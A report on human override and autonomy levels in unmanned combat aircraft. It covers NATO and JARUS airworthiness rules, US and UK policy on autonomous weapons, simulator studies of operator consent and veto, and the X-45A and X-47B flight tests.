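The manual abort must work at every speed up to the refusal speed or the rotation speed, whichever is lower. Above the refusal speed, the aircraft can no longer stop safely. At the rotation speed, it raises its nose to leave the ground. Suppose a jet rotates at 75 metres per second. On a long runway it might be able to stop safely from 80, so the abort must work until rotation. On a short runway the refusal speed might be only 60. If the jet gains 3 metres per second every second, neither a human nor the machine can safely stop it in the last five seconds before rotation.

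An automatic abort covers roughly the same part of the take-off run and stops the aircraft if a dangerous fault occurs or the aircraft goes beyond set limits. The paragraph on the manual abort uses "must", while the one on automatic take-off opens with "should", which the glossary defines as preferred but not mandatory. This difference may be a drafting accident, since the individual items on automatic take-off include a "shall". Either way, an aircraft with an automatic abort still needs a manual one.

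NATO also wants designers to include crew and system response delays when they calculate the stopping distance, so the runway must have room for the distance the aircraft covers during those delays. The abort control must allow a rapid and precise reaction. It must be at the first menu level if the control station uses pull-down menus, and otherwise it needs its own knob or lever. By contrast, terminating the flight takes two distinct actions, because doing so by mistake could destroy a healthy aircraft.

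Landing has a similar limit, defined by height instead of speed. The crew must be able to order a go-around, meaning a climb away for another attempt, down to a "decision point" below which the aircraft might hit the ground and be damaged. The software must also be able to start a go-around by itself above that point. After touchdown, the software steers and brakes until the aircraft stops or is slow enough for the crew to take over for taxiing. The Turkish charts lack this landing handoff.

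These design requirements don't specify how accurately the aircraft must stay on the centreline in conditions such as fog. A separate European standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation Systems Performance Standard for RPAS Automatic Take-off and Landing* (2021), deals with equipment performance. It covers fixed-wing aircraft at military and civilian airfields of low and medium complexity, flying on instruments without visual help from the remote pilot.

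### Lost link and changes of control station

NATO's 2009 code gives the crew two modes of control in flight. In automatic mode, the aircraft follows a flight plan that the crew can load or change. In semi-automatic mode, the crew command height, heading and speed, and the software moves the control surfaces. The crew must be able to switch between the two modes at any time in flight, and to intervene whenever safe control requires it. The exceptions include total loss of the data link, landing below the decision point, and descent under a parachute.

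Another exception covers the "launch phase", before the aircraft reaches the minimum conditions for safe flight. The glossary limits "launch" to take-offs with a catapult or rocket. Under a strict reading, the crew of a jet that has just left a runway must therefore still be able to intervene, but it isn't clear what they could usefully do at that height and speed.

The designers must write a strategy for a lost link, get the certifying authority to approve it and put it in the flight manual. The aircraft must try to reconnect by itself, and the control station must warn the crew with both a sound and a visual signal. Under the accompanying guidance, the aircraft should also carry a stored route and look for any available control station, not only the one it lost. Meanwhile, the crew's display should show the aircraft's probable position. No rule dictates whether the aircraft circles, goes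 home or heads for an empty area. This is sensible because the safest choice over a city differs from the safest choice at sea.

The aircraft also needs an emergency recovery capability, which can be a means of ending the flight immediately, a procedure that limits the danger to people below, or both. Blowing up the aircraft in the air does not meet this requirement.

When control passes between two stations, everyone in both crews must be able to see which station has control. The first station may not disconnect until the second has acknowledged the connection and the level of control it needs. The settings in the two stations should be identical before and after the change. The same rules apply when control moves between two desks in one station.

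The rule requires "positive control" throughout the handover, but under the guidance, designers should assess how long no station controls the aircraft. Presumably a very short gap is acceptable if the aircraft can keep flying safely through it. The code sets no maximum, so each certifying authority has to decide how long the gap can be.

### The JARUS levels and combat aircraft

NATO's code describes what the crew can do but assigns no level. In 2023, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, published a scale in its *Methodology for Evaluation of Automation for UAS Operations*. The scale, paraphrased in the table, grades each function separately, within the conditions that function was designed for.

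| Level | Name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Performs the function without help |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Performs it with support from the machine |
| 2 | Task reduction | Shares it with the machine, which takes over part of the work |
| 3 | Supervised automation | Monitors the machine and intervenes as needed |
| 4 | Manage by exception | Need not monitor, but can intervene after an alert |
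| 5 | Full automation | Cannot intervene in real time |

At level 3 the human has to notice a problem, while at level 4 the machine has to report it. "Manage by exception" therefore differs slightly from management by exception on Sheridan's scale, where the human has a limited time to veto the machine's action.

Level 5 applies whenever a human cannot intervene, whether by design or because of practical limits. On this reading, an automatic take-off under the NATO code is at level 3 while the crew can still abort, then at level 5 for the few seconds when they cannot stop the aircraft safely. Losing the link moves every function that depends on remote supervision to level 5, whatever level the manufacturer claims.

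Joyce, writing for Australia's Air and Space Power Centre in December 2025, grades combat aircraft by autonomy. He classes the MQ-9A Reaper as remotely controlled and the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an Australian unmanned aircraft that flies with crewed ones, as semi-autonomous. A human mission commander directs the Ghost Bat's team, and the aircraft's flight and sensing are highly automated, but it cannot make lethal decisions by itself. Joyce puts the American CCA designs and Turkey's Kızılelma in the same "human-on-the-loop" group.

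He equates semi-autonomy with level 4 and full autonomy with level 5, at which the aircraft chooses its own flight path, selects targets and attacks them without human intervention. He cites JARUS for this top level, but the targeting part is probably his own addition, because the JARUS scale is meant for judging the safety of unmanned aircraft operations. He also gives the whole aircraft one level, whereas JARUS would rate each function separately. For example, a Ghost Bat could be at level 4 for navigation and no higher than level 2 for weapon release.

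Joyce expects fully autonomous combat aircraft at a workable cost only in the 2040s. He compares them with driverless cars, which took 43 years to get from a Japanese laboratory to taxis in Arizona. The analogy is loose, because driverless cars have to deal with pedestrians rather than enemies trying to shoot them down. The forecast is also little help in predicting when weapons rules will matter, because a machine can count as an autonomous weapon under those rules long before it can do everything he lists at level 5.

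### Where airworthiness rules stop

NATO's code excludes the carriage and release of weapons. It also excludes flight in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do, which probably includes much of what the upper Turkish levels describe. A country may still certify an armed aircraft under the code if its weapons functions, when inactive, are sufficiently separate from the rest of the system. The certificate then shows that the weapons won't make the aircraft unsafe while they are switched off.

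Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) tries to fill some of this gap with *Certified Category UAS*, a chapter of its design manual that accepts the third edition of STANAG 4671 only with additional requirements. The chapter also warns that, as of about 2021, designers and authorities had not used the standard enough for it to have a proven safety record.

For weapons, DASA starts from the fact that no pilot is on board. A pilot might feel an unexpected release through the airframe, or see that a missile has failed to leave its rack. A remote crew depend on data from a link that may be slow, broken or corrupted. Designers therefore have to account for the pilot's absence in their safety work. Points to consider include extra independent safety locks on weapon release, protection against a corrupted signal that arms a weapon, and a means of making an armed weapon safe when the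 link is failing. Weapons may also need to go into a predetermined safe state if the link is lost.

DASA requires designers to account for the missing pilot but only asks them to consider the individual measures in this list. It also doesn't define the safe state, which is probably a locked release for a bomb still on its rack and might be a harmless dive into the sea for a missile already in flight, if the sea is within reach.

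### US Directive 3000.09

Weapons rules start from the attack and mostly ignore the flying. The best-known is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Congress has since required the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2023 text has three main definitions, paraphrased here:

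- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the system fails. The 2012 version called it "human-supervised".

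These definitions don't depend on whether a person or a machine flies the aircraft. Suppose an unmanned aircraft takes off by itself, finds its way around a storm, and searches a valley for two hours without human input. It detects three vehicles and ranks them. The mission leader selects one, and the aircraft works out when to fire and guides the missile. The directive allows all of this in a semi-autonomous weapon system because a person chose the target. Conversely, an onboard defensive weapon that picks out incoming missiles and shoots at them is autonomous even if a UAV pilot steers the aircraft by hand for the entire flight.

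The boundary is less clear when the operator selects a group of targets. In the directive, this means a discrete group, such as a particular tank formation. If the mission leader selects a formation and the aircraft decides which tank to hit first, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the leader orders the aircraft to attack any tanks it finds within 50 kilometres, the aircraft is selecting the targets. Cases in between, such as a formation that splits up after the leader selects it, will be harder to classify.

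Under the directive, an aircraft would be autonomous if it picks its own target and fires unless someone vetoes the attack within a set time, such as the Turkish silence period, because it needs no further human input. It is also operator-supervised if the mission leader can stop the attack in time. The classification depends on the design, so it stays the same even if the leader is too busy to answer.

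The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. An exemption added in 2023 covers operator-supervised systems that defend deployed unmanned vehicles against materiel targets, meaning objects rather than people. A supervised system that autonomously shoots down missiles aimed at an unmanned combat aircraft could therefore be fielded without that review. It is less clear whether a crewed enemy fighter would count as materiel.

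Under the American rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, a system that loses its link or has degraded communications must not select and engage new targets, but it may still engage those an authorised operator has already selected. If the mission leader selects a missile launcher and the link fails thirty seconds before release, the American rule permits the attack to continue. The Turkish charts require it to be cancelled, and under the Australian guidance the outcome depends on the safe state that the designers chose. Continuing the attack carries out a decision that someone has already made, but nobody can withdraw that decision if a school bus then stops beside the launcher.

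### How British policy differs

The United Kingdom has pledged not to develop fully autonomous weapons, whereas the United States requires a review of them. In its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence repeats this pledge from earlier doctrine and insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

The ministry's position is closer to the American one than it sounds, because it accepts two forms of human involvement. A person can supervise the weapon in real time, or people can set its operational parameters beforehand, such as where and for how long it may operate. Under the second form, a weapon could choose and attack a target that no one had seen, with no one able to stop it, provided the limits suited the circumstances. The directive would class that weapon as autonomous. The main difference is that a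 British programme must show that human involvement is adequate in its particular context, and cannot ask senior officials to approve going without it.

### What the rules mean by override

Both bodies of rules give people some power over the machine, but it takes several forms, which the table sets out.

| Form of control | What a person can do | When the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Stop a take-off or break off a landing | At the refusal or rotation speed, or at the decision point |
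| Intervene in flight | Change the route, height, heading or speed | When the link fails |
| Terminate the flight | End it deliberately to protect others | When the command can no longer reach the aircraft, unless it can act alone |
| Terminate an engagement | Stop an attack that the system has started | When it is too late to prevent the damage |
| Deactivate | Switch off a function, such as automatic engagement | When the command can no longer reach the system |
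| Exercise judgement beforehand | Choose targets, limits and rules | When the mission or weapon starts, unless someone can update it |

The last row describes a different kind of control from the others. A commander who limits a weapon to one valley for twenty minutes has made a real decision, and may have prevented more harm than a tired operator with a stop button would. But the commander can't respond to anything that happens during that time, and using the term "human control" for both arrangements hides this difference.

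The directive requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate system functions, but switching off target selection might not recall a missile that has already left the aircraft.

### Whether a working override should be compulsory

The argument for a compulsory override is that designers cannot plan for every situation, and the targeting software may be wrong in ways that testing didn't reveal. With an override, a person who sees the first attack go wrong can stop the second. Otherwise, the same fault could repeat across every aircraft that runs the software. The override also gives someone continuing responsibility for the attack, whereas approval given hours earlier may rest on information that is no longer true.

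However, requiring a working link doesn't guarantee one, because an enemy will try to jam it. An aircraft that must transmit regularly to prove that its override is available also gives away its position. DASA notes that separating the control station from the aircraft can remove a layer of protection against interference, and that the link gives access to much of the aircraft's control. An enemy who breaks into the override channel might be able to call off attacks or bring down the aircraft.

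Fast attacks also leave people little time to decide. If a missile approaches at 1,000 metres per second and the aircraft detects it 12 kilometres away, it arrives in 12 seconds. If link delays take two of those seconds and the defensive weapon needs four, a person has six left to understand the warning and decide. Several missiles arriving together would leave even less time for each. A person could still have an override, but it would mostly add a chance of stopping a correct response. People make that mistake with flight controls too. One crew cut the engine of a British Watchkeeper that was already climbing away from a failed landing.

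These objections are strong for functions that cannot safely stop. An aircraft beyond its refusal speed has to keep going, and one that loses its link has to fly somewhere, so requiring a human override at those moments would be pointless. NATO's code handles this reasonably well by stating where the human's power ends and requiring a plan for what the aircraft does next.

The objections are weaker for most attacks, because the aircraft can hold fire. If the link to a patrolling aircraft fails, waiting usually means missing a target. A rule could therefore require a working override for attacks and forbid new attacks without one, while still letting the aircraft navigate and avoid collisions. The rule would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, preferably limited to the missiles themselves. If the exception also covered whoever launched them, a defensive system that lost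 its link could attack people with no one able to stop it.

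## Simulator experiments on operators at different autonomy levels

A rule that lets a mission leader stop an attack helps only if the leader notices a problem and reacts before the weapon leaves the aircraft. Researchers have tested assumptions like this by seating people at simulated control stations, varying how much the machine does, and measuring how well human and machine perform together.

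### Consent and veto with several aircraft

In an early comparison by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), participants supervised up to four simulated unmanned aircraft under manual control, management by consent or management by exception, and the quality of the computer's advice also varied. Management by consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, which is how well people perceive what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next. But *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) reports that Ruff and other colleagues found no difference in a second study in 2004.

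Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment, which was closer to combat. They trained 12 people, a mix of students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, for 90 to 120 minutes. Each participant supervised four armed aircraft attacking enemy air defences in two half-hour sessions. Software did the basic flying throughout. The help with scheduling and weapons came in four versions, with three people assigned to each.

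| Version | Nearest Sheridan level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as text | Operator |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | 4 | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes | Operator |
| Super-active | 6 | Drew the timeline and handled the weapons | Computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

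Each session had either 7 or 13 unexpected events, such as new threats, new targets and system failures. In the quieter sessions, the four groups performed about equally well. In the busier ones, the active group did worst, and the other three did not differ significantly.

The computer's advice seems to have caused the trouble. It highlighted possible bottlenecks up to 15 minutes ahead, although the later ones were much less likely to happen. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely and kept asking headquarters to postpone attacks, which added to their work.

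Cummings and Mitchell consider the active version the closest to consent, so they contrast its poor result with the success of consent in the 2002 study. The comparison is loose, because at Sheridan's consent level the computer carries out its suggestion once the human approves, whereas in the active version the operator still had to arm and fire. The poor result is better evidence against this way of displaying predictions than against asking for approval.

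More worryingly, operators destroyed some targets in error. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to make sure that no aircraft attacked it. The 12 operators made this mistake seven times out of roughly 36 opportunities in the busy sessions, compared with once out of roughly 24 in the quiet sessions.

Operators with the veto had fewer actions to take and scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, but they destroyed more wrong targets than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as automation bias, a tendency not to look for evidence against what the computer proposes. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even where it improves overall performance, and might suit reconnaissance better.

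This evidence is weak because only three people used each version. The differences in wrong attacks between versions were not statistically significant, and the manual group also made more of these errors than the passive and active groups, although it had no automatic firing to trust. It is also unclear how long operators had to veto an action. The warning appeared up to 30 seconds before each action, but the simulation ran about four times faster than real time. If those were simulated seconds, operators had at most about 7.5 real seconds.

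*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested manual, partly automated and fully automated targeting, and its results offer a different argument for keeping weapon release under human control. In the partly automated version, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors with manual targeting than with either form of automation, but they responded faster in a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation.

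This result is a performance argument for requiring the pilot's consent, which is usually defended on legal or ethical grounds. It suggests that pilots stay more alert when they still have something to decide. But a pilot who responds quickly in a monitoring task would not necessarily approve fewer wrong attacks.

### Separate levels for separate tasks

The US *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy* (ALOA) test bed lets researchers study the function-by-function approach. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a simulated control station with separate autonomy levels for four tasks: allocating jobs to aircraft, planning routes, analysing imagery and controlling weapons. Each task can be manual, fully autonomous or somewhere in between.

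*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of experiments with ALOA at the Air Force Research Laboratory. These experiments varied the autonomy levels for allocation, routing and image analysis, so their results don't show what happens when the weapons level changes.

In the first experiment, participants supervised one or three aircraft and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking the software's imperfect recommendations. An aid can therefore add work if it produces answers faster than people can check them. Showing the reasons for each route could make checking easier, but speed would still be a poor measure of success because people who skip the check finish sooner.

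The next experiments tested whether tasks at different levels of automation interfere with each other. When new imaging jobs arrived, participants first assigned them to aircraft and then changed the routes to match. Each task could be set to a low or a high level of automation. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was low and the other high.

In a follow-up with a heavier workload and harder tasks, operators again performed better when the automation levels were similar across tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse performance with differing levels to mode errors, in which operators act on a mistaken idea of what the automation has been set to do. For example, if the machine sends out new routes automatically but only proposes which aircraft should take each job, an operator who has just watched the routes update could easily assume that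 the assignments have gone out too.

This is a problem for any scheme that lets crews choose levels function by function, including the eleven Turkish charts. Two tasks with two levels each were enough to slow people down. But the experiments compared widely separated levels, so a smaller difference might do less harm. Ruff and Calhoun also point out that what makes levels "equal" across tasks is unclear.

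Some participants also became complacent with highly automated routing, for instance missing a routing error after a series of correct routes. At the low level of automation, the software's reliability affected participants less because they did more of the work themselves.

### Automation that changes its own level

In adaptive automation, software changes the level of automation during the mission so that operators are neither complacent from too much nor overloaded from too little. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested this on people supervising one unmanned aircraft and one ground vehicle in five-minute reconnaissance missions. Participants identified targets, sent the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a target icon on the map changed position.

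In a preliminary experiment, 16 young adults noticed only 35 percent of the changes that happened while they were identifying targets. They noticed 13 percent when the ground vehicle had stopped and its status bar was flashing. A warning that draws attention to one vehicle can therefore cause an operator to miss changes elsewhere, which matters if the evidence for vetoing an attack is a small change on a crowded map.

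The main experiment had another 16 participants, who each completed 12 missions. In some missions, they identified every target themselves. In others, target-recognition software always took over this task halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. Missed changes served as an indirect sign of overload.

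Adaptive and fixed automation both reduced workload and helped participants notice changes. Adaptive automation helped more, but the reason is unclear. In the missions with high task load, every participant missed enough changes to trigger the adaptive automation, so it came on at the same point for everyone, as the fixed version did. Better timing therefore can't explain any advantage in those missions.

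The ALOA experiments raised a similar doubt. Their software adjusted the autonomy level for image analysis according to the participant's performance on several tasks. Participants did better than with a fixed level, and in the first experiment they preferred the adaptive version. At first the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, because good results at a high level made it hard to meet the criteria for a reduction. This kept people at the levels where complacency is most likely, so the experimenters changed the rules to make reductions easier.

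Ruff and Calhoun then compared performance-based changes with changes made after set times. The two groups, 24 people in all, did not differ significantly. Perhaps any change of level makes people pay attention again. The experiment doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well, especially as the performance-based group had more changes, and Ruff and Calhoun recommend a follow-up that matches the changes between pairs of participants. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance, Priority, and Frequency* (Miller, 2013) covers a trigger that also depends on how important and how frequent the tasks are.

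Changing the autonomy level automatically is riskier for weapons tasks than for imagery tasks, because the system would stop waiting for consent and instead act unless vetoed in time, just when an overloaded mission leader is least able to object.

Operators can also choose the level themselves, which is called adaptable automation. Participants noticed slightly more changes with it than with the adaptive version of ALOA but took slightly longer to analyse images, probably because choosing a level added work. For image analysis, highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which the system acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. If mission leaders could choose the level for weapons, their personalities could affect whether the aircraft needed their explicit consent to fire.

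Frequent changes in autonomy level also require controls that people can use quickly. Nineteen operators of unmanned aircraft tried a prototype that let them switch between flying by hand and giving spoken commands called "plays", which each start a planned series of actions. They generally found it promising. A later version added a middle option, in which the operator uses the stick to bend a line on the map into the aircraft's future path. People could typically do this in under a minute, and the experimenters estimated that it took 90 percent less attention time than flying the path by hand.

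Plays let one person direct many vehicles. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that operators effectively managed a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base, with software that recommends courses of action and plans the routes. This result doesn't establish that operators can check a dozen proposed attacks, which is a different skill.

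### When the automation fails

Small experiments like these can contradict one another by chance. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that autonomy levels can predict performance in complex systems, but even they call the criteria for choosing the studies reasonable.

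Many of the 18 experiments did not report the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. A value of +1 means every increase in automation went with a better result or, in the last row of the table, a higher workload. A value of −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no consistent direction.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
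|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work but worsen performance once people had to do the task by hand again. The correlations show the direction of the trend, not its size, so −0.34 doesn't mean people performed 34 percent worse. The workload result was borderline, since two experiments found much higher workload with more automation and six found the opposite.

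Only one of the 16 experiments with routine results had a negative correlation. That study, by Calhoun and colleagues, examined unmanned-aircraft routing and is apparently the same ALOA experiment in which people spent extra time checking the software's routes.

The trade-off looked sharpest at the boundary between the second and third stages of the 2000 model, where software goes from analysing information to also helping to choose or carry out an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure.

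The explanation is still plausible, because someone who chooses each action has to keep track of why it is necessary, and that knowledge remains useful when the automation stops working. During take-off, for example, software may display the remaining stopping distance and leave the pilot to decide whether to brake. If the software normally makes that decision too, the pilot may have no recent estimate of the stopping distance when the software fails.

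The loss after a failure matters most to a supervisor who has to take over suddenly. The supervisor must notice the failure, work out what the aircraft is doing, decide what to do and do it while the aircraft keeps moving. Training might reduce the loss, but none of the 18 experiments included a practice failure in participants' training.

The preliminary experiment in 2009 measured how long participants took to respond when the ground vehicle stopped and asked for help. In the missions with many aerial targets, they took an average of 3.8 seconds when the radio task was easy and 5.9 seconds when it was hard. They had to open the vehicle's camera view, look at the obstacle or area and choose whether to continue or reroute. This is the nearest measurement to a person taking over the flying of an aircraft, which neither Cummings and Mitchell nor Parasuraman and colleagues timed. An aircraft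 moving at 70 metres per second late in its take-off roll would travel about 270 to 410 metres in 3.8 to 5.9 seconds.

These times measure how quickly participants responded when the vehicle stopped, not how quickly they could take control of it. The participants expected seven stops in every five-minute mission, the status bar flashed to alert them, and the vehicle waited safely for an answer. A UAV pilot taking control of a failing aircraft would have to diagnose an unexpected fault and then fly, so 3.8 seconds is probably optimistic for a takeover.

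A slower handoff can help operators make better decisions. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which operators switched from one aircraft's camera to another's. An instant cut was quickest, but operators made better decisions about where to point the new camera when they first saw a computer-generated view that flew out from the old location and in to the new one. The fully automatic version of this transition took about seven and a half seconds. That delay is reasonable for an aircraft circling over the sea, but too long for one that has swerved off the centreline during take-off.

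### Do levels predict performance?

Human-factors researchers disagree about how much designers can infer from results like these. David Kaber, whose experiments are among the 18 in the meta-analysis, questioned how useful autonomy levels are for design and noted that trends differ between experiments. If a higher level helps in one simulator and hurts in another, designers can't reliably predict its effect in a third system from the level alone.

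Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can practically use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour emerges from interactions that designers can't deduce from a scale. They would rather study such systems directly and draw design principles from what they observe. On this view, the designers of an armed aircraft couldn't learn much from a two-task test with students about how eleven functions will behave together.

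Wickens (2017), who co-wrote both the 2000 model and the meta-analysis, defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. He argues that designers can simplify or elaborate the model of the trade-off between routine and failure performance to meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This is a moderate claim, because a model can be useful for showing where trouble is likely even if it doesn't predict exactly how people will perform.

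The experiments with unmanned aircraft support the sceptics on specific choices. Consent ranked best in 2002 and made no difference in 2004, and the version that Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to it ranked last. A designer could not have predicted these results from consent's level number alone. The details of the display and the workload clearly mattered a great deal.

Wickens's view is better supported on failures. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no effect and one found an improvement. This is reason enough to test takeovers especially carefully when the software chooses actions. The experiments don't show whether an aircraft needs consent or a veto window, or how long the window should be, so designers would have to test those choices with the actual controls and crews.

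### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator are not in danger and can't kill anyone. Parasuraman and colleagues paid their participants 15 dollars an hour, and Cummings and Mitchell offered 50 dollars to the best performer. Operators who hit a wrong target lost points. Real consequences might make a crew check more carefully, or frighten them into freezing or acting too soon, and researchers can't learn which from a points penalty.

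The sessions were also short, with frequent events in missions of five or thirty minutes. The crew of a real aircraft might watch a quiet screen for hours before a fault appears, and boredom and tiredness could make the losses after a failure much worse. Cummings and Mitchell sped up their simulation, which removed the long quiet periods needed to test this.

Most participants in the 18 combined experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with so few experts it could easily have missed a difference. Participants in the ALOA and Cummings and Mitchell experiments sat at control stations. A mission leader in a fighter also has to fly an aircraft, follow the formation and possibly evade missiles, so success with four aircraft at a control station doesn't show that a fighter pilot can manage that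 many while flying.

Most of these experiments also used planners, target recognisers and displays from 2013 or earlier, so their exact error rates and checking times are now mostly of historical interest. The human weaknesses, such as missing changes on a crowded map or losing track of which mode is active, are more likely to remain. Better software could even make complacency worse, because operators who see fewer errors may forget to check for them.

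*AvantGuard* (Jacobson, Waugh and colleagues, 2007) describes another Air Force test bed, in which an operator uses several unmanned aircraft to protect a convoy in a city. Researchers can set separate autonomy levels for searching, detecting threats, assessing them and avoiding them, and can make the software fail, particularly at detecting threats. But Jacobson and colleagues warn that every experiment will be "constrained by the limits" of the developer's imagination. An operator can practise for a false alarm or a missed ambush that somebody has programmed, but a real aircraft may do something that nobody thought to simulate.

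## Flight tests of control handoffs from take-off to landing

An aircraft on final approach reaches the runway within seconds even if no one has made a decision, whereas a simulated vehicle can wait at an obstacle until its operator answers. American test programmes have tried several ways of dividing control at such moments. A plan written before those flights was unusually explicit about which commands override others.

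### The FATE plan of 1997

The plan was for an unmanned demonstrator in Future Aircraft Technology Enhancements (FATE), a programme of the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory. Contractor slides, archived as the Federation of American Scientists' *FATE Control Station Vehicle Control/Autopilot Simulation & Ground Testing Capabilities*, describe three modes of flight:

- Automatic flight follows a programme that the crew load before launch. If nothing changes, nobody sends the aircraft a single command.
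- Directed flight consists of short orders, such as "hold" or "return to base", and settings for heading, speed and altitude. Directed commands override the programme.
- Manual flight steers the aircraft continuously from outside. It overrides both automatic and directed flight.

In this scheme, "manual" flight includes a ground-based autopilot taking over and landing the aircraft, because the aircraft receives the same commands over the link as it would from a person with a stick and throttle. Read strictly, the scheme would give the ground computer's commands priority over an operator's directed order to "pull up" during such a landing.

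The laboratory also required that the controller be able to intervene immediately. *FATE Control Station Ground Rules and Assumptions*, another part of the slides, interprets this as being able to send an order easily, "without going through a bunch of steps".

The aircraft could still override the controller. According to the Federation of American Scientists slides, it would pull up automatically in any mode if it predicted a collision with the ground, and its flight controls would ignore commands that could make it stall. The controller could also set a minimum altitude, below which the aircraft would not descend even if ordered to. The slides describe this limit as protection against "heat of the moment" commands. It enforces an earlier human decision over a later one, possibly by the same person. That makes sense on a test range, but the controller would need a quick way to remove the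 limit, if only to land.

The plan was to automate take-off and landing first, and the initial flights were meant to demonstrate both. Ground crew would start the engine from a wired panel. More than one automatic landing system might run at the same time so that they could check each other. Automatic taxiing could come later, with options that included following a truck or a buried wire.

The FATE demonstrator never flew. Pike (1998) reported that its designation might have been X-39. FlightGlobal wrote that the Air Force reportedly dropped funding for the demonstrator because it would have duplicated a combat aircraft project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. That project produced the X-45A.

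### The X-45A: changing stations in flight

The X-45A first flew on 22 May 2002. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight*, it flew an oval track at 7,500 feet for 14 minutes. Unlike the FATE aircraft, it could taxi by itself between the hangar and the runway. NASA's *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)* reports that the agency's engineers designed this taxiing system and the software rules that controlled the aircraft whenever its wheels were on the ground, including during take-off and landing.

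The person in charge was called a pilot-operator. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions*, people on the ground made the higher-level decisions and the aircraft did the "mechanical flying". In the FATE plan's terms, the normal modes were automatic and directed flight.

Boeing (2004) reported that in August 2004 a single pilot-operator controlled two X-45As as they flew preset formations and manoeuvred by themselves to hold their positions. This autonomy made it easier for one person to handle two aircraft, since the pilot-operator could not have flown both by hand.

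A flight on 9 December 2004 tested a handoff between control stations. According to Boeing (2004), a pilot-operator in California controlled the aircraft at departure over a direct radio link, then handed control to a colleague in Seattle, nearly 900 miles away. The Seattle pilot commanded several changes of altitude and speed by satellite for about six minutes, then returned control to the California team, which flew the aircraft back.

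A short delay on the satellite link matters little when a pilot orders the aircraft to climb, but it could be dangerous when someone is steering by hand near the ground. The test therefore limited the distant pilot to tasks that could tolerate the delay and kept take-off and landing under local control. Boeing called the handoff "safe and secure" but didn't report whether there was a moment when neither station had control. It also didn't describe a trial in which the link failed halfway through the transfer, which would have been a much harder test.

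On its 52nd flight, in 2005, the X-45A also created a new flight plan to stay out of range of several simulated missile sites that switched on during the flight. Boeing (2005) described the aircraft as "always managed by the pilot-operator". That could mean the pilot had to approve the new route before the aircraft flew it, which would be level 5 on the first Autonomous Control Levels chart, or could only reject it, which would be level 6.

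Boeing planned that when a target appeared unexpectedly, the aircraft would share information and determine which of them was best placed to strike. They would then request clearance to attack from a ground controller, according to FlightGlobal.

### The X-47B: consent to land on a carrier

The Navy's X-47B came later, but people controlled its taxiing much more closely. On a carrier's deck, a director stands in front of each aircraft and guides the pilot with hand signals. According to the X-47B's maker, Northrop Grumman, a deck operator stood behind the director and used a portable control unit to turn the signals into digital commands. A team tried this aboard USS *Harry S. Truman* in December 2012. One operator told Navy Recognition that they moved the aircraft over the arresting wire and to and from the catapults.

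A flight deck is crowded, and a person walking near the aircraft can see an obstruction or a sailor in the way. Keeping the director's signals also let other people on deck understand what the aircraft was about to do. For these reasons, the arrangement was not a step backwards from the X-45A.

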